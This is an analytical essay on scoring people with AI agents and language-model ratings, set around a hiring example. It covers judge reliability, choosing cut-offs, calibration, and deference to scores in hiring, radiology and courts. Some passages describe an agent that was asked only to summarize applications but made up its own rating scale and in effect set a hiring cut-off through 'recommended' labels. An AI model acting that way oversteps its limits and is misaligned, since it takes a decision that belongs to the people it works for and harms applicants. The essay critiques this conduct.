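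Agreement among models is a poor substitute for checking with people. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded workplace documents and images that agents had produced. Its grades had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.79 for text but −0.26 for visual work, though neither figure is precise because there were only 24 items of each kind. On a much larger set of visual work, the grades from GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.87, so comparing only the two models would have made the visual grades seem sound.

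### Wording and scale

Small decisions about how to ask for a score can have large effects. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested ten models with different prompts and rating scales. The models did well at rating how positive or toxic a sentence was, typically differing from people by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and they beat standard programs for detecting toxic text. But changing the scale could shift the bias in the ratings by up to 0.93 points. When the task was to say whether an answer was correct, switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points.

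The wording of a prompt can affect a model's judgments more than randomness in its output does. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests models that judge how other models use software tools. For one combination of judge and judged model, changing the prompt's structure moved the judge's accuracy by more than five percentage points, while changing the temperature, which controls randomness, moved it by at most 0.6. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each judgment 50 times and found another source of error, which is that making a model pick a winner can exaggerate the evidence that one answer is better.

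It is also hard to predict which instructions will help. Corsi and colleagues' most accurate prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash left out the university's marking criteria, but a reviewer who approved prompts by reading them would probably have preferred one that included the criteria.

### Models as research instruments

Some social scientists now use language models as measuring instruments. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how much generative AI could help with each of 18,796 work tasks from a database of US occupations. This took six hours and cost about $5. Combined by occupation, the ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with an established index of how exposed jobs are to AI. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated 3,666 of the tasks, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with Haiku's.

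These results are good for the price, but others in the paper are less favorable. The established index draws on ratings by GPT-4 as well as by people, so the 0.85 is partly agreement between language models. The correlation with a version that uses human ratings was 0.76, which is still high. On 114 tasks that GPT-4o-mini also rated, its ratings correlated at only 0.41 with Haiku's and 0.31 with Sonnet's. According to the abstract, differences between tasks are larger than the effect of the prompt, but the paper's own breakdown attributes 14% of the variation to the tasks and 22% to the prompt. One of the four prompts reversed the question, which may account for some of the prompt's share.

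Espinal Maya also uses one model's scores to help correct statistically for the effect of errors in another's. This works only if the two models' errors are independent. Corsi and colleagues, and Zhao and Li, found that models share many of their errors.

Most researchers who use such scores check them less thoroughly. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers from leading journals and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept. Those papers contained 50 measurement tasks. For 29 of the tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. They reported no validation for eight. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind, and the usual kind was a comparison with human labels or another existing measure. In some cases the human labels covered a tiny sample, such as 50 posts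 out of 68,000. Many papers also left out the exact prompt or the model version, so nobody could repeat the measurement.

A recruiter who finds a column of ratings in a report is unlikely to check them more thoroughly than these researchers checked theirs, because the researchers had to satisfy peer reviewers and the recruiter has nobody to satisfy.

### What agents add

A researcher who tests a single prompt knows exactly what the model read and what question it answered. The agent in the hiring example chose its own scale, and it could also have gathered different evidence for each applicant, for example by opening one applicant's portfolio website and failing to load another's. The ratings in the same column would then reflect different amounts of information.

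*Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a system in which some agents inspect and run a piece of software and another agent grades it from the evidence they collect. The developers keep the rubric fixed and require the grading agent to distinguish a defect the other agents observed from a failure to get the evidence. Under the same rule, an applicant would not lose points because a website was down. The developers add that a grade can come out the same every time and still differ from the one people would give.

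Few studies test agents as scorers of people. Zhao and Wei examined 40 works on AI in recruitment and concluded that the recent ones on agents are "not a mature evidence base for autonomous employment decisions". Some of these works test whether an agent can find suitable candidates, but Zhao and Wei point out that success at finding them does not show that a hiring decision based on the search would be fair or related to the job.

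*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of 25 models that judge text, provides the most direct comparison between an agent and a single prompt. Rewording a request without changing its meaning reduced agreement on all four tasks in the study. The study also ran one judge inside an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and take several steps. When given an identical prompt repeatedly, the judge agreed with itself much less inside the harness than when called directly. This is a reason to test agents separately, but the comparison covers only one kind of task, so it cannot show how unreliable agents are in general.

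Agents might also score people better than single prompts do. An agent can check whether a qualification exists, or look for a document missing from an application. Nobody appears to have measured whether such steps make ratings of people more accurate, and the single-prompt studies cannot show whether they do.

### What a validation would cover

Roy and colleagues treat readiness for use as a property of a whole configured system, including its prompts, screening rules and scoring format. The results from the three British universities support this, since the best model depended on where the assignments came from. Permission for "GPT" to rate applicants would therefore be too broad. It would have to specify the model version, the instructions, the rubric and scale, the tools and sources the agent may use, and the kind of people it may score.

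A change to any of these could undermine the evidence, but some changes are easier to correct than others. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), two models graded 989 research reports that agents had written. One model scored them 8.0 points lower on average, but both ranked the agents in nearly the same order. An employer who switched between two such models could keep the ranking but would need to adjust the cut-off, because models use the same scale differently. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73.

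Other changes, such as switching models, can alter the ranking itself. Sonnet's ratings in Espinal Maya's study were 8.6 points higher than Haiku's on average, but individual ratings commonly differed by far more than that, in both directions, so subtracting 8.6 from every Sonnet score would not have made the two sets interchangeable. Both models come from the same company, so even an upgrade within one product line can change who ranks first.

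An employer may not control when the model changes. Casabianca and colleagues note that companies offering models over the internet retire old versions on their own schedule, and a vendor can replace the model inside a product without renaming the product. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts four successive releases of one model, MiniMax-M2, as four separate judges. Casabianca and colleagues recommend periodically rescoring a fixed set of responses and deciding how much variation is acceptable.

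To check the fit rating, the employer could keep 200 old applications that experts have rated, and have the system score them after every change. Scoring them 20 times would cost about a dollar at the price Espinal Maya paid. Résumés are longer than task descriptions, so the real cost would be higher, but still small. The expert ratings would cost much more, but the employer could reuse them until the job or the applicant pool changed.

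If the new scores matched the old ones about as well as two ordinary runs match each other, earlier evidence about job performance should still apply. If only the average score had changed, a new cut-off might be enough. If the ranking of applicants had changed, or the scores agreed less with the experts, the employer would need new evidence.

An agent that makes up its own rubric is harder to check in this way, but the employer could give it the same folder and request 50 times, then see how well the 50 rankings agree with each other and with the experts. Close agreement would suggest that the agent's choice of rubric makes little difference.

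## How cut-offs turn scores into decisions

Even with a reliable ranking of 1,000 applicants, a recruiter does not know how many to interview. Someone has to choose a cut-off, the score at which the decision or label changes. If the cut-off is 70, an applicant with a fit rating of 72 gets an interview and one with 68 does not.

Because the ratings are imperfect, any cut-off will lead the employer to interview some unsuitable people (false alarms) and pass over some suitable ones (misses). Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses, so choosing a cut-off means deciding which error is worse. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie give the example of a licensing test for airline pilots, where passing a bad pilot is clearly worse than failing a good one. In schools, people disagree about whether it does more harm to fail a weak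 student or to pass one. Zieky and Perie regard this as a question of values that evidence cannot settle.

When an agent gives a recruiter a label instead of a score, the recruiter can't tell where the agent set the cut-off. Suppose an applicant has a 30% chance of being suitable, in a pool where the average is 10%. The agent could write "recommended" because the applicant is three times as likely to be suitable as the average applicant, or "not recommended" because the applicant is probably unsuitable.

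Labels such as "high risk" have the same problem. Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes a model that predicts which children will enter foster care. In one test, the developers put the 7% of children with the highest predictions in a "Very High" group. Within two years, 36% of that group had entered foster care, compared with 9% of all children in the sample. The group's risk was four times the average, but most of the children in it did not enter care in that time.

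### Asking experts where the line should be

In education and professional licensing, panels of experts often recommend the cut-off. NCME's *Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) quotes Kane's distinction between the performance standard, which is the lowest level of performance that is good enough for some purpose, and the passing score, which is a point on the test's scale. For a warehouse job, the standard might be "can learn to pack orders accurately within a month", and the passing score would be the test score that corresponds to that standard.

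In 1971, William Angoff described one common method for setting a cut-off, crediting it to Ledyard Tucker. Suppose an employer has a safety test with five questions. A panel of judges first agrees on how to describe a borderline candidate, someone who knows just enough to work safely. Each judge then estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. A judge who finds this awkward can imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get the question right.

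One judge's estimates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. They add up to 3.2, the score this judge expects a borderline candidate to get. If two other judges arrive at 2.8 and 3.6, the average of the three is also 3.2. Candidates can only get a whole number of questions right, so somebody must still decide whether 3 is enough. Ricker treats the standard deviation of the judges' totals, here 0.4, as a measure of how uncertain the cut-off is.

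A real panel would be larger, usually with 10 to 15 judges. Zieky and Perie recommend that the judges with the highest and lowest estimates explain their reasons, after which everyone may revise their estimates. They also recommend checking the result against real test scores, because it is hard to guess how an imaginary test-taker would do. They say that no "true" cut-off exists, and that another equally good panel would probably choose a different one. The panel's number is therefore provisional. Policymakers with the authority to do so set the final cut-off, and may lower it if they would rather pass a doubtful candidate than fail one.

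Angoff's method doesn't work for the fit rating, which has no questions, but Zieky and Perie describe one that would. Judges who know the job pick out real applicants they consider borderline, without seeing the ratings. The median rating of those applicants becomes the cut-off. If their ratings are spread over most of the scale, the judges may disagree about what is adequate, or the rating may measure something other than what they were judging.

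### Calculating a line from costs

A cut-off can also come from an explicit comparison of the two errors. Let p be the probability that an applicant is suitable, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Interviewing this applicant has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the interview is wasted only if the applicant is unsuitable. Not interviewing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Interviewing is the cheaper choice when

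p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20. The employer should then interview anyone with more than a 20% chance of being suitable, including people who are probably unsuitable. This version of the formula assumes that correct decisions do no harm.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general version, with an example from credit cards. Suppose refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer, approving a fraudulent one costs it the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. The bank should then refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 4%, so a fraud score of 10% would justify approving the first and refusing the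 second.

To set a cut-off, an employer only needs to decide how many times worse it is to miss a suitable applicant than to interview an unsuitable one. Few employers could say what a missed applicant costs in dollars, but they don't need to. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. This is a cut-off of 10%, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an employer who would hold up to five interviews to find one suitable person has chosen a cut-off of 20%.

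The ratio also depends on whose losses count. The company in the example has one vacancy. If 100 applicants are suitable and the recruiter misses 30, the company still has 70 to choose from and loses very little, but each of the 30 loses a chance at the job. If the company counts only its own losses, it might consider a miss less serious than a wasted interview, which would put the cut-off above 0.50. A ratio of four to one makes more sense if the company has many such jobs to fill or gives some weight to the applicants' interests.

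If nobody chooses a ratio, the software may supply one. In the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the default cut-off for sorting cases into two classes is a probability of 0.5, which weights the two errors equally. The library's documentation calls this "most likely not optimal". An agent that sorts applicants into "recommended" and "not recommended" has also used some ratio, but there may be no setting that shows it.

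### Why a rating of 72 is not a 72% chance

The cost formula requires a calibrated probability. Predictions are calibrated if they match how often things happen, so that among applicants given a 20% chance of being suitable, about 20 in 100 are. Rating applicants from 0 to 100 doesn't ensure this. An agent that used the fit ratings as probabilities in the formula would interview everyone rated above 20, which could be nearly the whole pool.

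A score can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction from a cancer model by ten. The patients stay in the same order, so a measure based only on ranking does not change. But a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4%, and would probably decline a biopsy he needed.

Another example is the score that Allegheny County gives its call screeners, the staff who decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Scores run from 1 to 20, and each represents 5% of the children in an older set of cases, ordered by predicted risk, so 20 means the top 5%. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that the authorities remove children with a score of 20 from their homes less than half the time, though a screener could easily take that score to mean near-certainty.

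To calibrate the fit rating, the employer would need outcomes. Suppose it finds 200 past applicants with ratings between 65 and 75, and 40 of them proved suitable. A rating in that range then means roughly a 20% chance of being suitable. Elkan recommends a similar approach for a type of software that tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The user finds by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired probability. The employer needs to know only which rating means 20%, so the other ratings don't have to be probabilities. As in a predictive study, though, it won't have outcomes for the people it rejected.

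### How the pool changes the result

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants are suitable, so the base rate is 10%. The rating has a sensitivity of 70%, so it flags 70% of the suitable applicants for interview. Its specificity is 85%, so it correctly leaves out 85% of the unsuitable ones. It therefore flags 70 suitable people and 15% of the other 900, which is 135. Only 34% of the 205 people flagged are suitable, which may surprise the recruiter given the rating's sensitivity and specificity. The share is low because there are nine times as many unsuitable applicants as suitable ones.

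Now suppose the company advertises on a bigger website and attracts 1,000 applicants, of whom only 20 are suitable. The same rating flags 14 suitable people and 147 unsuitable ones, so only 9% of the shortlist is suitable. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability for a known change in the base rate by multiplying the odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. Here the odds that a shortlisted applicant is suitable fall from 70:135 to 14:147. This works only if suitable and unsuitable people each get the same spread of ratings as before, which may not be true of applicants from a different website.

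Whether the shortlist is worth using depends on the alternatives. Decision curve analysis, a method Vickers and a colleague introduced in 2006, compares them by their net benefit:

net benefit = (suitable people interviewed / all applicants) − (unsuitable people interviewed / all applicants) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the cut-off as a probability. At t = 0.20, the last fraction is 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, so four wasted interviews offset the benefit of finding one suitable applicant. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, the shortlist has a net benefit of 0.070 − 0.135 × 0.25, or 0.036, which is equivalent to finding 36 suitable people per 1,000 applicants with no wasted interviews. Interviewing everyone has a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.900 × 0.25, or −0.125, and interviewing nobody has a net benefit of 0.

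The comparison is useful even if the employer isn't sure of the four-to-one ratio, because the shortlist is the best of the three options as long as a miss is between about 2 and 25 times as bad as a wasted interview. Below that range, interviewing no one is best, and above it, interviewing everyone is. The base rate matters more, as the following figures for t = 0.20 show.

| Suitable people among 1,000 applicants | People flagged | Share of those flagged who are suitable | Net benefit of interviewing those flagged | Net benefit of interviewing everyone |
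|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 161 | 9% | −0.023 | −0.225 |
| 100 | 205 | 34% | 0.036 | −0.125 |
| 300 | 315 | 67% | 0.184 | 0.125 |
| 500 | 425 | 82% | 0.331 | 0.375 |

With 20 suitable applicants, interviewing the shortlist is worse than interviewing nobody, so the employer should look for applicants elsewhere or find a better rating. With 500, interviewing everyone is better even though the shortlist looks excellent, because 26% of the people left off it are suitable, which is above the cut-off. A scoring permission based only on sensitivity and specificity would apply equally to all four pools, so it would also need to state the range of base rates for which the evidence holds.

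### People near the line

Measurement error is most likely to change a decision when someone's score is near the cut-off. With the SEM of 6.7 points calculated earlier and normally distributed errors, someone whose average over many ratings would be 68 has about a 38% chance of getting 70 or more in a single rating. Someone whose average would be 72 has about a 62% chance. If each were rated once, there is roughly a one in seven chance that only the first person would get an interview.

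If the 205 flagged applicants are those rated 70 or above, and the ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, about 250 of the 1,000 applicants are within one SEM of that cut-off. If the agent rated everyone again with a reliability of 0.80, about 70 of the 205 would lose their places on the shortlist to other applicants. Even at a reliability of 0.98, close to what Zhao and Li found for the average of three model runs, about 23 would.

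The employer could respond by having a person read every application rated between 63 and 77. This would take about four hours at a minute each, and it would focus human attention on the cases where the rating is least informative. But it would also create two new cut-offs, at 63 and 77, with applicants close to each.

A model update can have a larger effect if the cut-off stays the same. Suppose a new version gives everyone 5 points more. A cut-off of 70 would then flag about 312 people instead of 205. If the new version gave everyone 5 points less, the same cut-off would flag about 124. The applicants would be no better or worse than before, but the employer might attribute the change to the quality of that month's pool.

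### Two disputed lines

In 1995, more than 26,000 people took a written test to become Chicago firefighters. The pass mark was 65 out of 100. After the test, the city divided the applicants into three groups, according to SCOTUSblog's *The Court challenges expectations in review of firefighter testing*. It called those who scored at least 89 "well qualified" and hired at random from that group. It called those who scored 65 to 88 "qualified" but told them they were unlikely to be hired, as Justia's *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2011) records.

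The higher line excluded a large share of Black applicants, who sued. The ABA Journal reported that the city had used it because so many people had applied. In 2005, a federal judge found that the city had not justified it. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2014) quotes the court calling 89 a "statistically meaningless bench-mark". The fund, which represented the applicants, also says the city went against its own expert's advice.

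An appeals court ruled for the applicants in 2011. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2011) quotes the court's suggestion that hiring in order of score might have been easier to defend, because preferring someone with 100 to someone with 85 might have been necessary even if preferring a 90 to an 88 was not. But the city had treated everyone from 65 to 88 alike, and everyone from 89 up alike. The court ordered the city to hire 111 of the Black applicants it had passed over and to pay others tens of millions of dollars.

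Chicago was entitled to decide whom it hired and had a practical reason to shorten the list, but it had no evidence that people above the cut-off of 89 would make better firefighters than people just below it. Choosing the cut-off after the test was not necessarily wrong, since Zieky and Perie let judges see likely pass rates before settling on one, but the city needed a job-related reason for choosing 89.

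Allegheny County's cut-offs have more research behind them, but people still dispute them. If any child in a report scores 18 or more and the report includes a child aged 16 or under, the call screener sees "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, by the tool's developers Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), puts 24% of reports in this category. Another label marks low-risk families, whom the county by default does not investigate. This label originally applied to scores of 10 or less where every child was at least 12 years old. In October 2019 the county extended it to scores of 12 or less where every child was at least 7. That moved a family with one eight-year-old and a score of 12 from the screener's discretion to a default of no investigation, though nothing about the family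 had changed.

The high-risk cut-off seems to have had a large effect on decisions. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared the period before the county had any such tool with the period after October 2019, adjusting for differences between cases. For children who met the high-risk definition, the probability of an investigation rose from 55.8% to 77.2%. For those in the next category down, it fell from 52.8% to 51.6%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Other policies changed between the two periods, and the pandemic began during the second, so the label and its default may not account for the whole increase.

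The ACLU objects to how the county turns children's scores into a single label for the family. In its hypothetical example, children aged 5, 10 and 15 have scores of 5, 10 and 18. The alleged victim is the youngest, but the county labels the whole family high-risk because it uses the highest score. When the ACLU applied the county's rules to older data, 33% of households with a Black member got the high-risk label, compared with 20% of other households. The ACLU argues that such choices are policy decisions that never had meaningful democratic oversight.

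Some evidence also supports the county. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that high-risk children were more likely than others to go to hospital with injuries, although the link was weaker for Black children. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the racial gap in investigations narrowed from 5.0 to 3.4 percentage points. They also point out that nobody knows the true rate of neglect in either group, so a gap does not by itself show who is being treated wrongly. But their study compares the whole system with the previous one, so it cannot show whether the cut-off should be 18 or 19. That choice depends partly on how many unnecessary investigations the public will accept to find one child in danger.

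### Permission to score and permission to set a line

Jacobs and Mulligan, in The Regulatory Review, say that government decisions clearly call for public input when they turn a vague idea such as "appropriate" into a fixed number or choose between false positives and false negatives. Setting a cut-off involves both. A private employer has no public to consult in this sense, but someone at the company still needs the authority to make the choice. Asking the agent to summarize applications did not give it that authority.

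Scoring and choosing a cut-off also need different kinds of justification. A psychologist could check whether outcomes given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, but has no special standing to decide how many wasted interviews are acceptable to avoid missing one suitable applicant. So permission to score should not include permission to choose a cut-off. With only permission to score, an agent could report that an applicant has a 30% chance of being suitable, with the margin of error, but could not write "not recommended".

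One objection to withholding the label is that the recruiter will still apply a cut-off, only an unwritten one. A recruiter with 1,000 probabilities might stop when the week's interview slots are full, and may stop at a different probability the following week. A written cut-off can at least be challenged, as Chicago's was. This is a good argument for having somebody set a cut-off in advance, but not for letting the agent choose it. Once a hiring manager has recorded a cut-off of 20% and the reasons for it, the agent can compare each applicant's probability with it and write "interview" or "do not interview", which is much closer to clerical work than choosing the cut-off is.

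Kane's distinction suggests who would need to approve later changes. If a model update gives the same applicants higher ratings, an engineer could work out which new rating corresponds to a 20% chance and move the passing score there, because the standard has stayed the same. Changing the 20% to 30% would trade more missed applicants for fewer wasted interviews, so the engineer would need the hiring manager's approval.

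## How far decision-makers defer to a number

After a hiring manager sets a cut-off, the agent can write "interview" or "do not interview" beside each name, but the recruiter can still disagree. People who sell or use scores can therefore argue that a score does no harm by itself, because a person makes the decision. Workday makes a similar argument in *Mobley* when it says it made none of the decisions. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) report in *No Thoughts Just AI* that keeping a person involved is also the usual advice for hiring software, and cite a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review.

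The argument depends on what people do with the score. They defer to it when they adopt it in place of the judgment they would otherwise have made. Deference also has legal consequences, since the EU's highest court has asked whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score. Someone whose own judgment is worse than the score will decide better by following it. A recruiter can therefore err by accepting bad ratings or by ignoring good ones, and researchers have found many cases of both.

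### Laboratory experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to favor suggestions from automated systems. A related problem, complacency, is failing to keep checking a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links complacency to having several tasks at once, when manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A recruiter with 1,000 applications and other duties is in much the same position.

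Software can sway doctors too. According to the Radiological Society of North America, several earlier studies showed that older detection software could make radiologists worse at reading mammograms. *Automation Bias in Mammography* reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks.

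AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports how often radiologists chose the right category for a mammogram when given a suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. If the radiologists had ignored the suggestions, and the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult, each group's accuracy should have been about the same in both cases. All of them were qualified to disagree, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

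Wilson and colleagues ran a similar test on hiring. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online panel and analyzed 1,526 decisions by the 528 whose data were usable. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers threw out any decision that selected that person. Participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI whose racial bias the researchers controlled.

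Participants had to choose three people, which meant favoring one group over the other. Without recommendations, they favored the white applicants for high-status jobs 49% of the time. They did so 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white applicants, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the others. The researchers also tested a milder bias, based on how three real language models had ranked résumés. There, the AI favored white applicants for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

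These are large effects, but they may overstate how willing people are to accept a bad rating. The four main applicants were equally good, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie before the time ran out. The AI never recommended the unqualified applicant, so we don't know how many participants would have followed such a recommendation. Still, ties and near-ties are common near a cut-off, and the experiment shows that a biased score can decide most of them.

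Other researchers have measured how far people move toward advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had people make an estimate, see some advice and then revise the estimate. They calculated

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If a recruiter would have rated an applicant 60, sees the agent's score of 80 and settles on 69, the weight is 9/20, or 0.45.

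In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. People who thought it came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for people who thought it came from other participants. The gap was similar when 215 people predicted the popularity of songs (37% and 21%) and when 286 people predicted romantic attraction (38% and 26%). Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result for romantic attraction, and on average the researchers expected people to rely more on advice from other people.

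Those researchers may have been thinking of work like *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five studies with 2,367 participants, people predicted either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether to base a cash bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in every study. In the first, it would have earned people an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. In the airline task, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

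Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts next to the true answers were less likely to bet on the model than those who had not. This held even among participants who saw both the model's and a person's forecasts, 83% of whom had seen the model outperform the person. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing a person's mistakes did not reliably reduce confidence in the person.

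The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had no record of the algorithm's mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any forecasts. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing past performance, 66% of people chose the algorithm over their own estimate, and 88% chose it over another participant's. So people seem fairly willing to rely on an algorithm until they see it make a mistake, and then they may give up on it too quickly.

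The recruiter will find out when someone the agent rated highly turns out to be bad at the job, but not when someone it rated low would have been excellent, because that person never gets the chance to show it. The recruiter could therefore lose faith in high ratings while continuing to trust low ones, whatever their accuracy.

### Evidence from courts

Judges in several US states receive risk scores when they decide whether to release people before trial. They have much more at stake than laboratory participants, who risk a small bonus at most.

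In 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with lower risk scores. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). It rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. The law professor Megan Stevenson, who studied the change, told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways". By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

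The recommendations did affect some decisions, and the economist Albright has studied why. Kentucky had used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976, as the Minneapolis Fed explains, so the 2011 change added recommendations to a system that already produced scores. The recommendation of no money bail applied only to scores below a cut-off, so Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score by comparing cases on either side of the cut-off, before and after June 2011.

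A recommendation may influence a judge by changing what the judge expects a defendant to do. Albright's alternative explanation is that it changes how much blame the judge might face for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, people may blame the judge, but the judge can point to an official recommendation in favor of release. Albright says lenient recommendations provide "cover" in this way. A judge could therefore follow a recommendation without believing it.

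Albright also found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Overrides can therefore be unfair themselves, and may not correct unfairness in a score.

The Kentucky figures compare decisions over time, so other changes in the courts could have affected them. A randomized trial avoids this problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, which its researchers believe was the first real-world trial of this kind with judges and algorithmic risk scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data from the trial.

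The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula combines these ratings with other information, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the PSA. They calculated the recommendation in every case, so they could measure how often the judge's decision matched a recommendation the judge had not seen.

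The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of the 943 cases without the PSA and 24.5% of the 948 cases with it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) is small but probably not due to chance. The judge agreed with about 75% of the recommendations after seeing them, but this is not evidence of strong deference, because the judge would have agreed with about 70% anyway. Similarly, an employer who found that its recruiters followed 90% of an agent's ratings could not tell from that figure how much the ratings had influenced them.

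Accuracy was harder to measure. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody can know whether the person would have committed a crime if released without it. Randomization partly solves this problem, because the share of people who would have stayed out of trouble should be the same with and without the PSA. The researchers don't know this share, but it cancels out when they subtract one error rate from the other. They found that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

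The judge seems to have been right to resist the PSA's recommendations. When the judge's decision differed from the recommendation, the recommendation was harsher about 70% of the time. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the PSA automatically would have produced more errors, especially cash bail for people who would not have offended. Replacing the judge with a large language model also made decisions less accurate. Human review was a safeguard in this court, although the judge did just as well without the score.

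These results come from live hearings in one county. *Triage Score* (2026) describes another randomized trial of the PSA, in Utah, where judges make the first release decision online from paper files. These judges decide without meeting the person, which is closer to a recruiter's work and may give a score more influence.

### Why people defer in some settings and not others

Workload is probably one reason people defer to scores. Wilson and colleagues gave participants about a minute for each qualified applicant, to match the time pressure of real résumé screening. They also mention a company that reported cutting its hiring time by 90% with AI screening tools. An employer can't save that much time if recruiters still read every application as carefully as before. A recruiter with 1,000 summaries to read has the same incentive to trust the fit column.

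Expertise also made people rely less on advice in two experiments, but whether this improved their decisions depended on whether the advice was good. The most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong suggestions. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, whose work involves forecasting, on a weight estimate and three forecasts about business and world events. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, so their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

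A third influence is who gets blamed for a bad outcome. In Kentucky, following a lenient recommendation protected the judge from blame, and ignoring one had no official penalty. Allegheny County makes its high-risk label harder to ignore, because only a supervisor can override the default investigation. A recruiter has an incentive to reject people with low ratings. If the recruiter interviews someone rated 50 and the hire goes badly, a manager may ask why the recruiter ignored the rating, but nobody is likely to ask about a good applicant the recruiter rejected with the same rating.

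People may also defer less when they form their own view before seeing the advice. Logg and colleagues' participants had to commit to an estimate first, and on average they moved less than halfway toward the advice. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw the recommendations alongside the résumés and followed them closely. These studies don't settle whether the order matters, because the tasks differ in too many other ways and neither team compared the two orders directly. The fit column is an extreme case because the recruiter sees the rating first, and it determines which summaries the recruiter reads at all.

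Scores also usually come without any indication of their uncertainty. Dratsch, one of the mammography researchers, suggests showing users how confident the system is. For the fit ratings, the employer could replace 68 and 72 with ranges that show their margins of error. Because the ranges overlap, the recruiter would have an obvious reason to read both summaries. This would probably reduce deference on close calls, but the mammography experiment did not test it, and a recruiter in a hurry could still sort by the midpoints of the ranges.

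### What people have tried

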